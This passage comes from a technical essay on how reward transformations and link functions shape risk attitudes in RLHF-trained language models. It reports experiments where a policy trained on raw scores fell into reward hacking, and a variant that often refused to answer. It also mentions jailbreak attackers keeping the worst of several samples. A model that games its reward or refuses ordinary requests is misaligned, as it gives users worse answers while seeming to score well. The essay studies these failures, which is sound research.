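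Comparing raw and transformed rewards at equal KL matters because the transformation weakens optimization at a given β and also changes the shape of the reward scale. To reach similar divergences on helpfulness, Wang and colleagues needed β between about 0.09 and 0.29 with raw scores but between 0.02 and 0.14 with transformed ones. The β/g′(r) rule explains why the transformed scores needed smaller values. If the smallest values in the two ranges correspond, the local coefficient 0.02/(1 − p) is below 0.09 for responses with a win probability p under about 78%, so optimization is stronger for those responses than with raw scores and weaker for better ones.

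At matched KL, the policy trained on transformed scores gave fewer answers with very low scores and fewer with very high ones, as one would expect from a policy that is averse to risk in score. However, the experiments included no explicit gambles, and most of the spread in scores may reflect differences between prompts. The policy also relied less on two habits that the reward models favoured, formatting helpful answers as lists and telling users to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer.

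Centring the raw scores without applying the log-sigmoid did not change performance, as the theory predicts for a linear g. Applying the log-sigmoid to the scores without centring them made the policy worse than the baseline, because a fixed centre of zero is too low for some prompts and too high for others.

The transformation also changes the effect of adding several rewards. The sum of two transformed scores is the logarithm of the product of two win probabilities, which is the chance of being good on both counts if the two judgments are independent. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one response has win probabilities of 90% on each of two properties, and another has 45% and 99%. Their raw scores have the same sum, but the transformed scores favour the balanced response by 1.8 to 1 at β = 1. When Wang and colleagues trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, summing transformed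 scores did better than any weighted sum of raw scores they tried. It also did better in best-of-n sampling, because the transformation changes how the summed scores rank responses.

In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) left the helpfulness score unchanged and replaced the harmlessness score r with log(1 + r) above zero and 2r below zero. Negative harmlessness scores therefore count double, while each further gain above zero adds less. They trained a Gemma 2B model on the sum of the two rewards and used a larger Gemma model to compare its answers with those of a model trained on the sum of the untransformed scores. Excluding ties, the answers of the model trained with the transformation won 75% of comparisons for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness.

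Most of this came from the steeper line below zero. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed the curve above zero, harmlessness fell slightly and helpfulness rose slightly. When they removed the doubled slope below zero, helpfulness dropped sharply because the model often avoided answering. They don't centre the scores by prompt, so the same threshold can be strict for one prompt and lenient for another.

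### Bounded rewards

The log-sigmoid has an upper limit but no lower one. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend limits on both sides. They argue that a reward for reinforcement learning should rise quickly at first and then level off, and they use

u = σ( r − r_ref )

averaged over one or more responses sampled from the reference policy. They call the method Preference as Reward (PAR). Under Bradley–Terry, this is the objective of identity preference optimization with a reward model supplying the probabilities, so the policy is neutral in win probability when chance decides. The next table gives the redesign's odds against the safe fix at β = 1, with the comparison response as the reference point.

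| What decides between 99% and 30% | Raw score | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own continuation | 8.8 to 1 | 1 to 1.32 | 1 to 1.16 |
| Chance | 1.15 to 1 | 1 to 1.56 | 1 to 1.23 |
| Which rater judges | 1 to 3.1 | 1 to 1.32 | 1 to 1.23 |

Fu and colleagues are mainly concerned with stability. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. Large rewards make the critic's targets vary widely, which leads to poor predictions and erratic updates to the policy. Fu and colleagues prove that bounded rewards keep the variance of these targets below a fixed limit.

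Their first experiments used Gemma2-2B, trained on about 33,000 filtered examples from UltraFeedback with a KL coefficient of 0.005. DeepSeek-V3 compared each trained model with the fine-tuned model from which training started. The table gives results after one pass through the data. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2.0 and are corrected for answer length. MT-Bench scores multi-turn conversations out of ten.

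| Reward | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| Standardized by running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 1.5 |
| Clipped to one deviation around the running mean | 0% | 1.3 |
| Scaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.9 |
| Log-sigmoid (Wang and colleagues) | 47.6% | 4.8 |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | 70.8% | 5.1 |

The model trained on raw scores had collapsed into reward hacking, with its scores rising as its answers got worse. When asked for help with a presentation on chips in aerospace, it strung technical words together without meaning. The model trained with the log-sigmoid avoided this collapse on the benchmarks, but its win rate was slightly below the starting model's, possibly because the log-sigmoid has no lower limit, so very poor answers still give the critic extreme targets.

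These figures don't show that the sigmoid's curvature causes most of the gain. Min-max scaling is linear at any given moment, so it acts like a larger β, and it came within four points of PAR. All the methods used the same nominal β, but the sigmoid's slope never exceeds one quarter, so PAR also raises the effective KL coefficient at least fourfold. Fu and colleagues found separately that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 on raw scores improved the win rate. Standardizing is also linear, and it probably failed because dividing by the standard deviation weakens optimization much less than dividing by the full range.

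The curve seems to matter more in longer training. Over a second pass through the data, win rates fell for the min-max method but stayed high for PAR. Where the curve is steepest also matters. Fu and colleagues tried a steeper sigmoid with its midpoint at a reward 3 above the reference sample's, which corresponds to a win probability of about 95%. Its slope at the start of training is several hundred times smaller than PAR's, and it rewards improvement most in answers that are already very good. The policy learned slowly and then began to hack the reward.

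The same paper gives a reason to avoid steep slopes at the top. The win probability implied by the reward model tracked DeepSeek-V3's judgments up to about 80%, but the relationship weakened above that. The safe fix and the excellent redesign are both above 80%, and raw scores favour the redesign because of the difference between 85% and 99%, where these reward models were least trustworthy.

In a second set of experiments, Fu and colleagues compared PAR only with raw scores, using four base models, Anthropic's helpfulness data and GPT-5-nano as the judge. With PPO, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B collapsed when trained on raw scores, while PAR kept Llama's win rate above 60%. Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse with either reward.

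Under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), PAR helped less. Llama3.1-8B ended with a win rate of about 62% with PAR and 52% with raw scores, but Qwen3 did slightly better with raw scores, 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues favour the explanation that GRPO has no critic to destabilize. GRPO also takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average reward of several answers to the same prompt, and divides by their standard deviation. If the answers' scores all lie on the same nearly straight stretch of the sigmoid, the division restores the gaps that the sigmoid compressed.

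PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint of a training run. It mainly kept win rates high for longer, so the exact stopping time mattered less. Direct preference optimization outperformed training on either reward in several of these comparisons, with a win rate of about 74% for Llama.

Early stopping also affects what these results show about tilted policies. At β = 0.005, the optimum for a bounded reward is still extreme. The excellent redesign leads the safe fix by 0.14, which becomes 28 when divided by 0.005, so a policy that controlled the outcome would choose the redesign by about 700 billion to one. A network trained for one pass at a low learning rate stays well short of that optimum.

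### Exponentiated scores

Exponentiation bends the scale the other way. The family

u = exp(κr)/κ

runs from log-odds to odds. As κ approaches zero, u approaches r plus a constant that doesn't affect the policy, and at κ = 1 it is the odds themselves. Economists know the same family as constant relative risk aversion, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues write as (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ) for an amount C of some good. Taking the odds as the good and κ = 1 − γ gives u, apart from a constant. Ordinary reward training is then the case γ = 1, logarithmic utility.

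Pratt's coefficient with respect to score is −κ everywhere, so a positive κ makes the policy risk-seeking when the outcome depends on chance. The certainty equivalents match those in the earlier table for β_env = 1/κ. Training directly on u omits the logarithm taken after averaging in the earlier calculation, so the exponential also magnifies the gaps between options. The table uses β = 1.

| κ | Certainty equivalent if uncontrolled | Redesign against safe fix if uncontrolled | Redesign against safe fix if controlled |
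|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 46.0% | 1 to 2.7 | 1 to 1.5 |
| 0 (log-odds) | 86.7% | 1.15 to 1 | 8.8 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 93.0% | 3.7 to 1 | 118 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 96.6% | 345 to 1 | 1.9 million to 1 |
| 1 (odds) | 98.0% | about 10^19 to 1 | about 10^40 to 1 |

Negative values of κ make the policy risk-averse. The log-sigmoid shifts from behaving like the κ = 0 member of this family, for scores far below its reference point, to behaving like the κ = −1 member, for scores far above it.

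The enormous ratios arise because the tilted policy exponentiates the score again:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( exp(κr)/(κβ) )

At κ = 1 and β = 1, a response's weight is e raised to the power of its odds. Raising the probability from 99% to 99.9% increases the odds by 900 and multiplies the weight by about 10^391, which is too large for a computer's standard number format.

A larger β can't repair this. Raw scores at β = 1 weight the excellent redesign 17.5 times as heavily as the safe fix, and training on odds gives the same ratio at a β of about 33. But at that β, the policy barely distinguishes mediocre answers from decent ones and is very sensitive to small differences at the top. It weights the safe fix only 1.17 times as heavily as the failed redesign, compared with 13 times under raw scores, and gives a response at 99.9% nearly a trillion times the weight of one at 99%. An upward error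 of 1 in a score of 4.6 would multiply the weight by about 180.

In the idealized case where the scores of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution, the exponentiated objective has no optimum. The average of exp(r/β), which normalizes the ordinary tilted policy, is finite for every β. But the average of exp(exp(κr)/(κβ)) is infinite for any positive κ, because the double exponential grows faster than the normal distribution's tail shrinks. Shifting the policy towards even higher scores can therefore always raise the objective by more than the KL penalty lowers it. Heavy-tailed errors can cause a similar problem without any transformation. A language model with a length limit has only finitely many responses, so an optimum exists, but the response with the most extreme score dominates it.

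### Calibrating first

Exponentiation becomes manageable if the score has an upper limit. Balashankar and colleagues replace r with the percentile C, a step they call calibration, before applying any function. In practice they estimate C by sampling 100 responses per prompt from the reference policy and taking the fraction that score below the response in question, with ties counting half. C lies between 0 and 1, needs no separate centre and is the same for every increasing transformation of the original score. It depends only on how the responses rank, whereas a win probability also depends on how often raters would disagree.

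Calibration discards the reward gaps that made the redesign attractive. With the reference policy from the best-of-4 example, the failed redesign has a percentile of 0.125, the safe fix 0.5 and the excellent redesign 0.875. An uncontrolled redesign averages 0.5, so a policy trained on percentiles is indifferent between it and the safe fix, whether the excellent version's win probability is 86% or 99.99%.

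The developer then adds a risk attitude by choosing a function Φ of the percentile. Balashankar and colleagues base this choice on how people will use the trained model. If an application samples several answers and keeps the best, a failed attempt does little harm. Suppose a policy always attempts a redesign, and each attempt independently has an even chance of success. Its win probability is 64.5% for a single attempt, 81.8% for the better of two and 90.4% for the best of three, so it needs three attempts to exceed the safe fix's 85%. If an attacker instead samples repeatedly and keeps the worst answer, as some jailbreaking methods do, the win probability for the worst of four attempts is 34.3%.

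For best-of-n use, *InfAlign* derives the ideal Φ from the goal of beating the reference model when both models sample n answers and keep their best. Its slope is

Φ′(u) = n² · F(u)^(n−1) · u^(n−1)

where u is the percentile and F(u) is the chance that the trained policy's response falls below it. Improving a response at u matters only if the policy's other n − 1 draws are worse and the opponent's best draw is close to u. When β is large, F(u) is nearly u, so for n = 4 the slope is about 16u⁶. It is 34 times as steep at the 90th percentile as at the median. For n = 1 the slope is constant and Φ is the identity. For worst-of-n use, 1 − F(u) and 1 − u replace F(u) and u, and the curve is steepest at the bottom.

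F depends on the policy that results from training on Φ, so finding the ideal function requires alternating between the two until they agree. Balashankar and colleagues show that this calculation needs no language model. If no two responses tie, the win rate and the KL divergence depend only on Φ, β and n, so a uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 can stand in for any reference policy. In these calculations, two simple exponentials did almost as well as the ideal functions for n = 4:

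Φ(u) = exp(10u) for best-of-4, and Φ(u) = −exp(−10u) for worst-of-4

The first function is convex and would make the policy choose the redesign in the example, while the second is concave and would make it choose the safe fix. The convex function is 22,026 times as steep at the top percentile as at the bottom, but no percentile exceeds 1, so an extreme raw score can't dominate the policy as it can with exponentiated log-odds.

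Balashankar and colleagues tested this by training a PaLM-2 S policy with PPO against a PaLM-2 S reward model and judging the outputs with a larger PaLM-2 M reward model. Compared with the strongest competing method at similar KL divergence, the convex transformation raised best-of-4 win rates by up to 3% on Anthropic's helpfulness data and up to 8% on summaries of Reddit posts. The concave transformation raised worst-of-4 win rates on harmlessness by up to 5%. The judge model matched human preferences only about 77% of the time, so people may not notice some of the smaller gains.

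Calibration helped even when Φ was the identity. For single answers, it gave better win rates at a given KL divergence than identity preference optimization and two methods that imitate best-of-n sampling on both dialogue datasets, and similar win rates on summaries. In the reported tests, calibrated reward models also resisted misleading training data, keeping a higher accuracy when a stock phrase was added to the preferred answers in training and to the rejected answers in testing. Accuracy depends on which of two answers scores higher, and exact calibration preserves the order of all answers to a prompt. The higher accuracy must therefore come from some other difference between the models, perhaps in their training.

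Estimating percentiles from 100 samples limits how finely the method can distinguish the best answers. Balashankar and colleagues give an error bound under which, with 95% confidence, every estimate for a prompt is within about 14 percentage points of the true percentile. Errors near the top are usually much smaller, but any response that beats all 100 samples gets a percentile of 1, so training does not favor one such response over another. The transformation also suits only the use the developer planned for. A policy that learned to attempt redesigns because users would keep the best of four responses will still attempt them for a user who asks once and would be better served by the safe fix.

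## Logistic against probit links

The link function determines how large a score gap corresponds to a given win rate, so it shapes the gaps between responses during fitting, before any transformation of the scores. All the log-odds above come from the logistic link, and people usually choose it for reasons that have little to do with risk. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) cites the Bradley–Terry model's wide use, many extensions and easier computation, and adds that its estimates are nearly identical to those from the main alternative, the probit link. But the two links differ most in the tails, so nearly identical estimates can still lead to opposite choices between gambles when a gamble includes outcomes there.

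### The noise behind each link

Both links come from adding random noise to each response's score at every comparison. A response wins when its lead in score before noise exceeds the other response's noise minus its own, so the link F is the distribution function of that difference.

Gumbel noise X has the distribution function exp(−e^(−x)), so E = e^(−X) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The response with the highest r + X also has the lowest e^(−r)·E, which is the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate e^r. The response whose event occurs first therefore wins the comparison. The two rates are the strengths s_i = e^(r_i) and s_j = e^(r_j), so response i wins with probability s_i/(s_i + s_j), which is the Bradley–Terry model.

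The difference between two independent normal noise terms is normal. If we use its standard deviation as the unit of score, the probability that response i beats response j is Φ(r_i − r_j), and a response that beats the comparison response with probability p has the score Φ⁻¹(p). This is the simplest version of a model the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) gives a more general version in which each item has its own noise variance, as in Siththaranjan and colleagues' model of rater disagreement. The probit link assumes that these variances are equal. If raters judged redesigns less consistently than small fixes, no single link would describe every pair, just as no single set of scores could when raters disagreed.

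*A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* (Stern, 1990) connects the two links by modeling a comparison as a contest in which each response scores points at random times, at a rate equal to its strength, and the first to reach k points wins. With k = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the logistic link. As k increases, the model approaches the probit.

Pairwise comparisons don't fully determine the noise distribution. Hamilton and colleagues describe another derivation of Bradley–Terry, due to Holman and Marley, in which each response gets an exponentially distributed value with mean equal to its strength, and the larger value wins. On the log scale, this noise is the mirror image of Gumbel noise, so two different noise distributions give the same link. In *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*, Yellott (1980) reviews his 1977 proof that pairs identify only the distribution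 of the noise difference, up to scale. Scores fitted to pairs therefore depend on the noise only through that distribution. Gumbel noise has further equivalents, but no other noise reproduces all the pairwise predictions of the normal model.

### Agreement in the middle and divergence in the tails

The two links use different units, so comparing their scores requires a conversion factor. Matching the slopes of the two curves at a 50% win probability gives a factor of about 1.60, which the earlier rule for rater disagreement uses. A factor of 1.702 works better over the whole range, keeping the curves within one percentage point of each other. When win probabilities are moderate, training on unconverted probit scores gives roughly the same policy as training on logistic scores with a β 1.7 times as large.

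The next table uses the factor 1.702. At β = 1, the tilted policy multiplies each response's reference probability by the weight shown, then normalizes.

| Win probability | Logistic score | Probit score, converted | Logistic weight | Probit weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.43 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.15 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.18 | 9 | 8.9 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.96 | 99 | 52 |
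| 99.9% | 6.91 | 5.26 | 999 | 192 |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | 6.33 | 9,999 | 561 |

The scores diverge because the two kinds of noise produce upsets at different rates. Far out in the logistic tail, each additional unit of lead divides the chance of an upset by about 2.7, while in the normal tail the divisor grows with each unit. A 1% upset rate therefore implies a larger lead under the logistic link. Raising the win rate from 99.9% to 99.99% multiplies the logistic weight by ten and the probit weight by less than three. A smaller β widens the gap because it raises both weights to a higher power. At β = 0.5, a response with a 99.9% win rate has a weight of about a million under the logistic link and about 37,000 under the probit.

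During fitting, the probit link also penalizes a pair more heavily than the logistic link when the chosen response scores far below the rejected one. If the chosen response trails by 6 on the common scale, the pair adds 6.0 to the logistic loss and 8.5 to the probit loss. If it trails by 9, the pair adds 9.0 and 16.6. A careless label on an easy pair therefore pulls the scores together more strongly under the probit link than under the logistic link.

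Statisticians have long found it hard to use data to choose between the two links. According to *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024), the two functions are nearly proportional except in the tails, so they usually fit data about equally well. *On the Predictive Properties of Binary Link Functions* (2015) treats the common links as equivalent in both structure and prediction. It cites the probabilist William Feller, who complained that researchers overused the logistic curve when normal, Cauchy and other curves fitted the same data as well or better.

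The two links may agree closely enough for prediction, but reward training uses the link in the other direction, to infer scores from win rates. At a lead of 4.6, the logistic link predicts a 99.0% win rate and the converted probit link predicts 99.7%, a difference that few datasets would reveal. But a 99% win rate implies a lead of 4.60 under the logistic link and 3.96 under the converted probit link, because both curves are nearly flat there and a small change in win rate corresponds to a large change in score.

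### The redesign under other links

A policy that averages scores from a link F has F⁻¹ as its utility function over win probability. Under the probit link, the safe fix has a score of 1.036, and the redesign's two outcomes have scores of 2.326 and −0.524. The redesign's average score is 0.901, which corresponds to a win probability of 81.6%. When chance determines the redesign's outcome, a policy trained on probit scores therefore chooses the safe fix. A policy trained on logistic scores chooses the redesign, because its average logistic score corresponds to a win probability of 86.7%.

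Neither rescaling the scores nor changing β can remove this disagreement. Multiplying every probit score by 1.702, or by any other positive number, scales 0.901 and 1.036 equally and leaves their order unchanged. At even chances, the probit policy would accept the redesign only if the excellent outcome had a win probability of at least 99.5%, compared with 98.7% for the logistic policy. With the original outcomes, the probit policy would require a 55% chance of success and the logistic policy 47%.

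The probit has the same general shape as the logit, so its policy is also risk-averse in win probability below 50% and risk-seeking above. Pratt's coefficient is −z/φ(z), where z is the unconverted probit score and φ is the normal density. At a win probability of 90%, the coefficient is −7.3 for the probit and −8.9 for the logit. At 10%, it is 7.3 and 8.9. The probit policy is therefore less attracted to excellent outcomes and less deterred by terrible ones. The earlier gamble, with a 90% chance of a 60% win probability and a 10% chance of a 0.1% win probability, has a certainty equivalent of 47% under the probit and 42% under the logit.

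The effect of the link depends on the source of the uncertainty. The table gives the odds of choosing the redesign over the safe fix at β = 1, with probit scores converted to the logistic scale with the factor 1.702.

| What decides between 99% and 30% | Logistic | Probit |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own continuation | 8.8 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Chance | 1.15 to 1 | 1 to 1.26 |
| Which rater judges | 1 to 3.1 | 1 to 3.1 |

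When raters disagree, the fit uses only the pooled win rate of 64.5%, where the links agree. When the policy controls the outcome, the calculation uses the 99% version directly, and switching to the probit link roughly halves the redesign's lead. The probit policy still favours the controlled redesign at any β below about 13.

Other links extend the range of possible risk attitudes. *Paired Comparisons Modeling using t-Distribution with Bayesian Analysis* (2020) mentions a 2009 model by Abbas and Aslam based on the Cauchy distribution. This distribution has very heavy tails, and its score for a win probability p is tan(π(p − 1/2)), where π ≈ 3.14. When p is near 100%, the score is almost proportional to the odds, so training on Cauchy scores resembles training on exponentiated log-odds. A linear link is at the other extreme, and its scores are win probabilities up to shifting and rescaling.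 All the certainty equivalents below come from the same three win probabilities, with chance deciding the redesign's outcome.

| Link | Redesign's certainty equivalent | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 64.5% | Safe fix |
| Probit | 81.6% | Safe fix |
| First to two points | 84.5% | Safe fix |
| Logistic (first to one point) | 86.7% | Redesign |
| Cauchy | 98.0% | Redesign |

In Stern's family, the choice already changes when a response needs two points to win instead of one. General knowledge about raters gives little basis for arguing that either contest describes them better.

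### Two links that fit the same comparisons

In the programming example, a direct comparison might reveal that the link is wrong, but *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) constructs a case in which it can't. Lemma 2 of the paper states that if the link is unknown, the best policy can be impossible to determine, even when there are only two candidate links and every comparison probability is known exactly.

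The proof uses three outcomes. Raters prefer the best to the middle one 70% of the time, the middle one to the worst 80% of the time, and the best to the worst 90.3% of the time. With the middle outcome's score set to zero, the logistic link fits these rates with scores of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. The first two rates correspond to odds of 7/3 and 4, and the product of these odds, 9.33, corresponds to the third rate, 90.3%.

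The second link is made of straight lines. It equals 1/2 + x for leads of up to 0.3, and beyond that its slope falls from 1 to 0.516. With scores of 0.2, 0 and −0.3, it gives 70% and 80% for the first two pairs. The lead of the best outcome over the worst is 0.5, for which the link gives 0.8 + 0.516 · 0.2, which is again 90.3%. (The printed formula isn't symmetric for leads below −0.3, but using the mirror image there fixes this without affecting the example.)

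Now suppose the policy can take the middle outcome for certain or a gamble between the best and the worst. The gamble breaks even when the chance of the best outcome is

1.386 / (1.386 + 0.847) = 62.1% under the logistic link

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 60.0% under the second link

At 61%, the gamble's average score is −0.024 under the logistic link and 0.005 under the probit link, so the policy trained on logistic scores refuses the gamble and the policy trained on probit scores accepts it. Further comparisons among these three outcomes could not show which policy is right.

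The lemma is correct, but its printed proof appears to swap the two probabilities. The proof gives the best outcome a 39% chance and the worst a 61% chance, and claims that the gamble is better than the sure outcome under the logistic reading and worse under the other. With those numbers, the gamble is worse under both readings, with averages of −0.515 and −0.105. Exchanging the probabilities restores the disagreement, but the gamble is then worse under the logistic reading and better under the other.

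The disagreement covers only about two percentage points of probability because all the win rates are moderate. Lemma 3, a companion result, has no such limit. If raters always choose the better outcome, the three win rates are all 100%, and scores of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit as well as scores of 1, 0 and −0.5. An even gamble between the best and worst outcomes is worse than the middle outcome on the first scale and better on the second. When raters are perfectly consistent, their comparisons contain no information about the distances between scores. Wang, Liu and Jin use the two lemmas to justify assuming a known link with a minimum slope in their algorithm.

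### Which comparisons separate the links

The example in Lemma 2 works because it contains only one chain of comparisons. Longer or more varied chains can be used to distinguish links, since each link has its own rule for combining two steps into one. The table shows how often A should beat C under each link if A beats B as often as B beats C.

| Each step | Logistic | Probit | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
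| 60% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 68.3% |
| 75% | 90.0% | 91.1% | 85.2% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 94.9% |

Chains of comparisons hardly distinguish the logistic link from the probit when each comparison is close, but they do better when preferences are stronger. If A is preferred to B 90% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time, we would expect C to be preferred to A in about 12 of 1,000 direct comparisons under the logistic link and about 5 under the probit. The Cauchy link is easier to rule out, which qualifies Feller's remark about goodness of fit.

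Random labels can make a logistic link look heavy-tailed, though. Suppose raters follow the logistic link but 10% of their labels are coin flips. If the recorded win rates are 90% for A over B and 90% for B over C, the recorded rate for A over C will be 94.7%, almost exactly what a Cauchy link predicts. Careless labels call for a correction, while a true Cauchy link would call for much larger scores at the top, so a test of the link would need a separate estimate of the error rate.

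Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, proves a general version of the argument from chains. If two links fit the same data, some increasing function m converts leads on one scale into leads on the other. Leads add up along a chain on both scales, so

m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v)

If the data contain chains with enough different values of u and v, the only increasing solutions are m(u) = a·u, so the two scales differ only in their unit. This settles every choice between gambles decided by chance. In the example from Lemma 2, adding one more response would help distinguish the links. If each of two successive steps has a 70% preference probability, the logistic link implies 84.5% across both steps and the probit link implies 85.2%, although detecting this difference would take thousands of comparisons.

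Chains of comparisons also affect how much the choice of link matters for the policy. Suppose raters follow the logistic link and prefer the excellent redesign to the safe fix 94.6% of the time. A developer fits a probit model to this comparison and to comparisons of the safe fix and the failed redesign with the comparison response. The data don't include a direct comparison between the excellent redesign and the comparison response, which the redesign would win 99% of the time. The excellent redesign then gets a probit score of 1.036 + 1.606 = 2.642, instead of the 2.326 implied by the direct comparison. This raises the redesign's certainty equivalent to 85.5%, so the probit policy accepts the redesign, as the logistic policy does.

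The reverse also holds. If raters follow the probit link, they prefer the excellent redesign to the safe fix 90.1% of the time. A logistic model fitted to the same three pairs gives the redesign a value of 82.5%, and the redesign is rejected. In both cases the raters' behaviour determines the choice, even though the developer assumed the wrong link. With still closer comparisons, the two sets of scores become almost exactly proportional. The assumed link has most influence when the data include direct, lopsided comparisons, because the whole distance between two scores is then estimated from a single win rate near 100%.

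Asking raters to pick the best of three responses reveals more about the noise than pairwise comparisons do, but their choices depend on more than the link. Suppose A beats each of two equally good rivals 75% of the time. Raters would then pick A from the three 60% of the time under Gumbel noise, 62% under normal noise and 64% under flipped Gumbel noise, even though flipped and ordinary Gumbel noise have the same pairwise link. Yellott reports that three-way choices can identify the noise for all the well-known distributions, and proves that full rankings of the same responses identify nothing further.

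*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) develops a test of whether data fit a given link. The test fits scores to half of the comparisons and measures the squared distance between predicted and observed win rates in the other half. It rejects the link if this distance exceeds the 95th percentile of distances in data simulated from that link.

Makur and Singh applied the test to the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard, where people compare the answers of two language models, using at most 200 comparisons per pair. For small groups of the most frequently compared models, both links fitted well, and only about 10% of random splits of the data exceeded the threshold. With 21 models, about 60% of splits exceeded it. In NBA basketball results, both links fitted a few seasons but failed over longer periods, which they attribute to changes in the teams' strength.

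These tests give little reason to prefer either link. Both links fail on the larger group of chatbots, which suggests a shared problem, such as several dimensions of quality or an effect of answer order, which the test tracks but neither link models. Measuring distance in win probability also makes the test insensitive to the tails. After two 90% steps, the links differ by 0.7 percentage points, which is about the sampling error of a win rate from 200 comparisons.

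### Learning without a known link

Kallus proposes learning the link and the policy together. As in DPO, each candidate policy implies a lead in log-probability for one response over another. DPO passes this lead through the logistic function to predict the rater's choice. One of Kallus's methods instead tries every non-decreasing function for each candidate policy and keeps the best pair of policy and function. This can make the training loss uneven and hard to optimize, so a second method estimates the link by regressing raters' choices on the lead, and a third uses rankings.

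The added freedom has several drawbacks. The proofs assume that the network can represent the best policy and that the comparisons cover the responses the reference policy would write. They still assume one score per response and the same noise for every pair. The comparisons no longer determine the unit of the score, because a flexible link can compensate for any rescaling. The developer therefore has to set a limit on KL divergence instead of relying on a fixed β. Kallus tested the methods on synthetic data and with Qwen3 models on UltraFeedback, as a proof of concept.

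A developer who averaged such learned scores over chance outcomes would refuse the redesign if the raters' noise were normal and accept it if the noise were Gumbel. The risk attitude would then depend on evidence about raters instead of on a convention. But that evidence shows how inconsistently people compare answers, and asking them to choose between lotteries would set the scale more directly.

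*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) avoids estimating distances between scores. Its algorithm makes a small random change to the policy's parameters and collects many pairs of batches of results, with one batch in each pair from the old version and one from the new. A rater says which batch in each pair is better on average. If most votes favour the new version, the algorithm moves the parameters in the direction of the change, and otherwise in the opposite direction. It needs only the sign of the difference in average score, so any increasing, symmetric link works, given some smoothness and a positive slope at zero.

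The result depends on batch size. Suppose a redesign has a 60% chance of a 99.5% win probability and a 40% chance of 0.01%. Its average log-odds are −0.51, far below the safe fix's 1.73. If raters follow the logistic link and compare one result at a time, the redesign still wins 58% of comparisons with the safe fix, because a disaster, however bad, loses only one comparison. With large batches, the vote would follow the average scores and favor the safe fix. But raters would have to weigh many successes against many disasters in their heads, and Zhang and Ying concede that people may not do this accurately. The method therefore leaves raters to decide how much a disaster should count.

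The convergence guarantee is also weak for language models. It covers only convergence to a point where small changes no longer improve the policy, which may not be the best policy. The error bound grows with the square root of the number of parameters, and halving the part that comes from having too few votes takes 16 times as many votes. The algorithm also maximizes the average score without a KL penalty, so its objective does not keep the policy near the kind of text that raters have seen.

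## Extreme scores, estimation error and heavy tails

The calculations so far used exact scores, but developers only have estimates from a limited number of comparisons. These estimates are least reliable near a win rate of 100%, where the logit is steepest. The tilted policy favors an overestimated option as much as it would if the score were correct, so errors in the scores also affect which gambles it takes.

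### Responses that never lose

If raters always prefer y to y′, the fitted score of y rises above that of y′ without limit, and as Azar and colleagues point out, the tilted policy then gives y′ a probability of zero whatever β is. The gap also grows without limit when the responses in one group win every comparison with those outside it, because raising all the group's scores together always improves the fit.

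Small samples of comparisons are often unanimous even when raters disagree. If raters prefer y 80% of the time, there is a 51% chance that three comparisons all favour it, and an 11% chance that ten do. Most preference datasets contain only one comparison per pair, so every win rate observed in them is 0% or 100%.

An infinite score also removes any limit on the risks the policy will take. Suppose raters compare the excellent redesign, whose true win probability is 99%, with the comparison response 100 times. There is a 37% chance that the redesign wins every time and gets an infinite fitted score. If the policy then averaged the fitted scores, it would give up the safe fix for a one-in-a-million chance of the redesign, because any positive probability times an infinite score is infinite.

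Standard reward training is less fragile than this suggests. Azar and colleagues attribute its robustness to underfitting, meaning that the reward model never reaches the infinite scores that would fit the data best, partly because developers regularize it. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model, although early stopping can help.

Regularization keeps the scores finite and largely determines their size. Suppose the fit adds a penalty of (λ/2)·d² on the lead d, and the data contain a single comparison, which y won. The penalized loss is smallest where σ(−d) = λd.

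| Penalty weight λ | Fitted lead | Implied win rate | Tilt factor at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 83.7% | 26 |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 96.6% | 830 |
| 0.001 | 5.24 | 99.5% | 36,000 |

If the true win rate is 80%, the correct factor is 16. Every row uses the same data, so the more than thousandfold difference between the top and bottom rows is due entirely to λ.

Smoothing the counts has a similar effect. If the developer adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to each pair, a response that won all n of its comparisons gets odds of n + 1 to 1. Three wins give odds of 4 to 1 and ten wins give 11 to 1, so the score depends partly on how often raters happened to compare the pair. Identity preference optimization avoids infinite values by averaging win probabilities instead, and the log-sigmoid transformation puts an upper limit on the scores.

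### Why uncertain scores attract the policy

Finite scores contain errors too. Suppose a response's true score is r and the reward model reports r + ε, where ε is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The response's tilt factor is exp(r/β)·exp(ε/β), and averaging over the errors gives

E[ exp((r + ε)/β) ] = exp(r/β) · exp( s²/(2β²) )

The second factor is 1.65 at s = β = 1 and 7.4 at s = 1 and β = 0.5. An overestimate raises a response's weight by more than an equal underestimate lowers it, so a group of responses with uncertain scores gets more total weight than an equally good group with precise scores.

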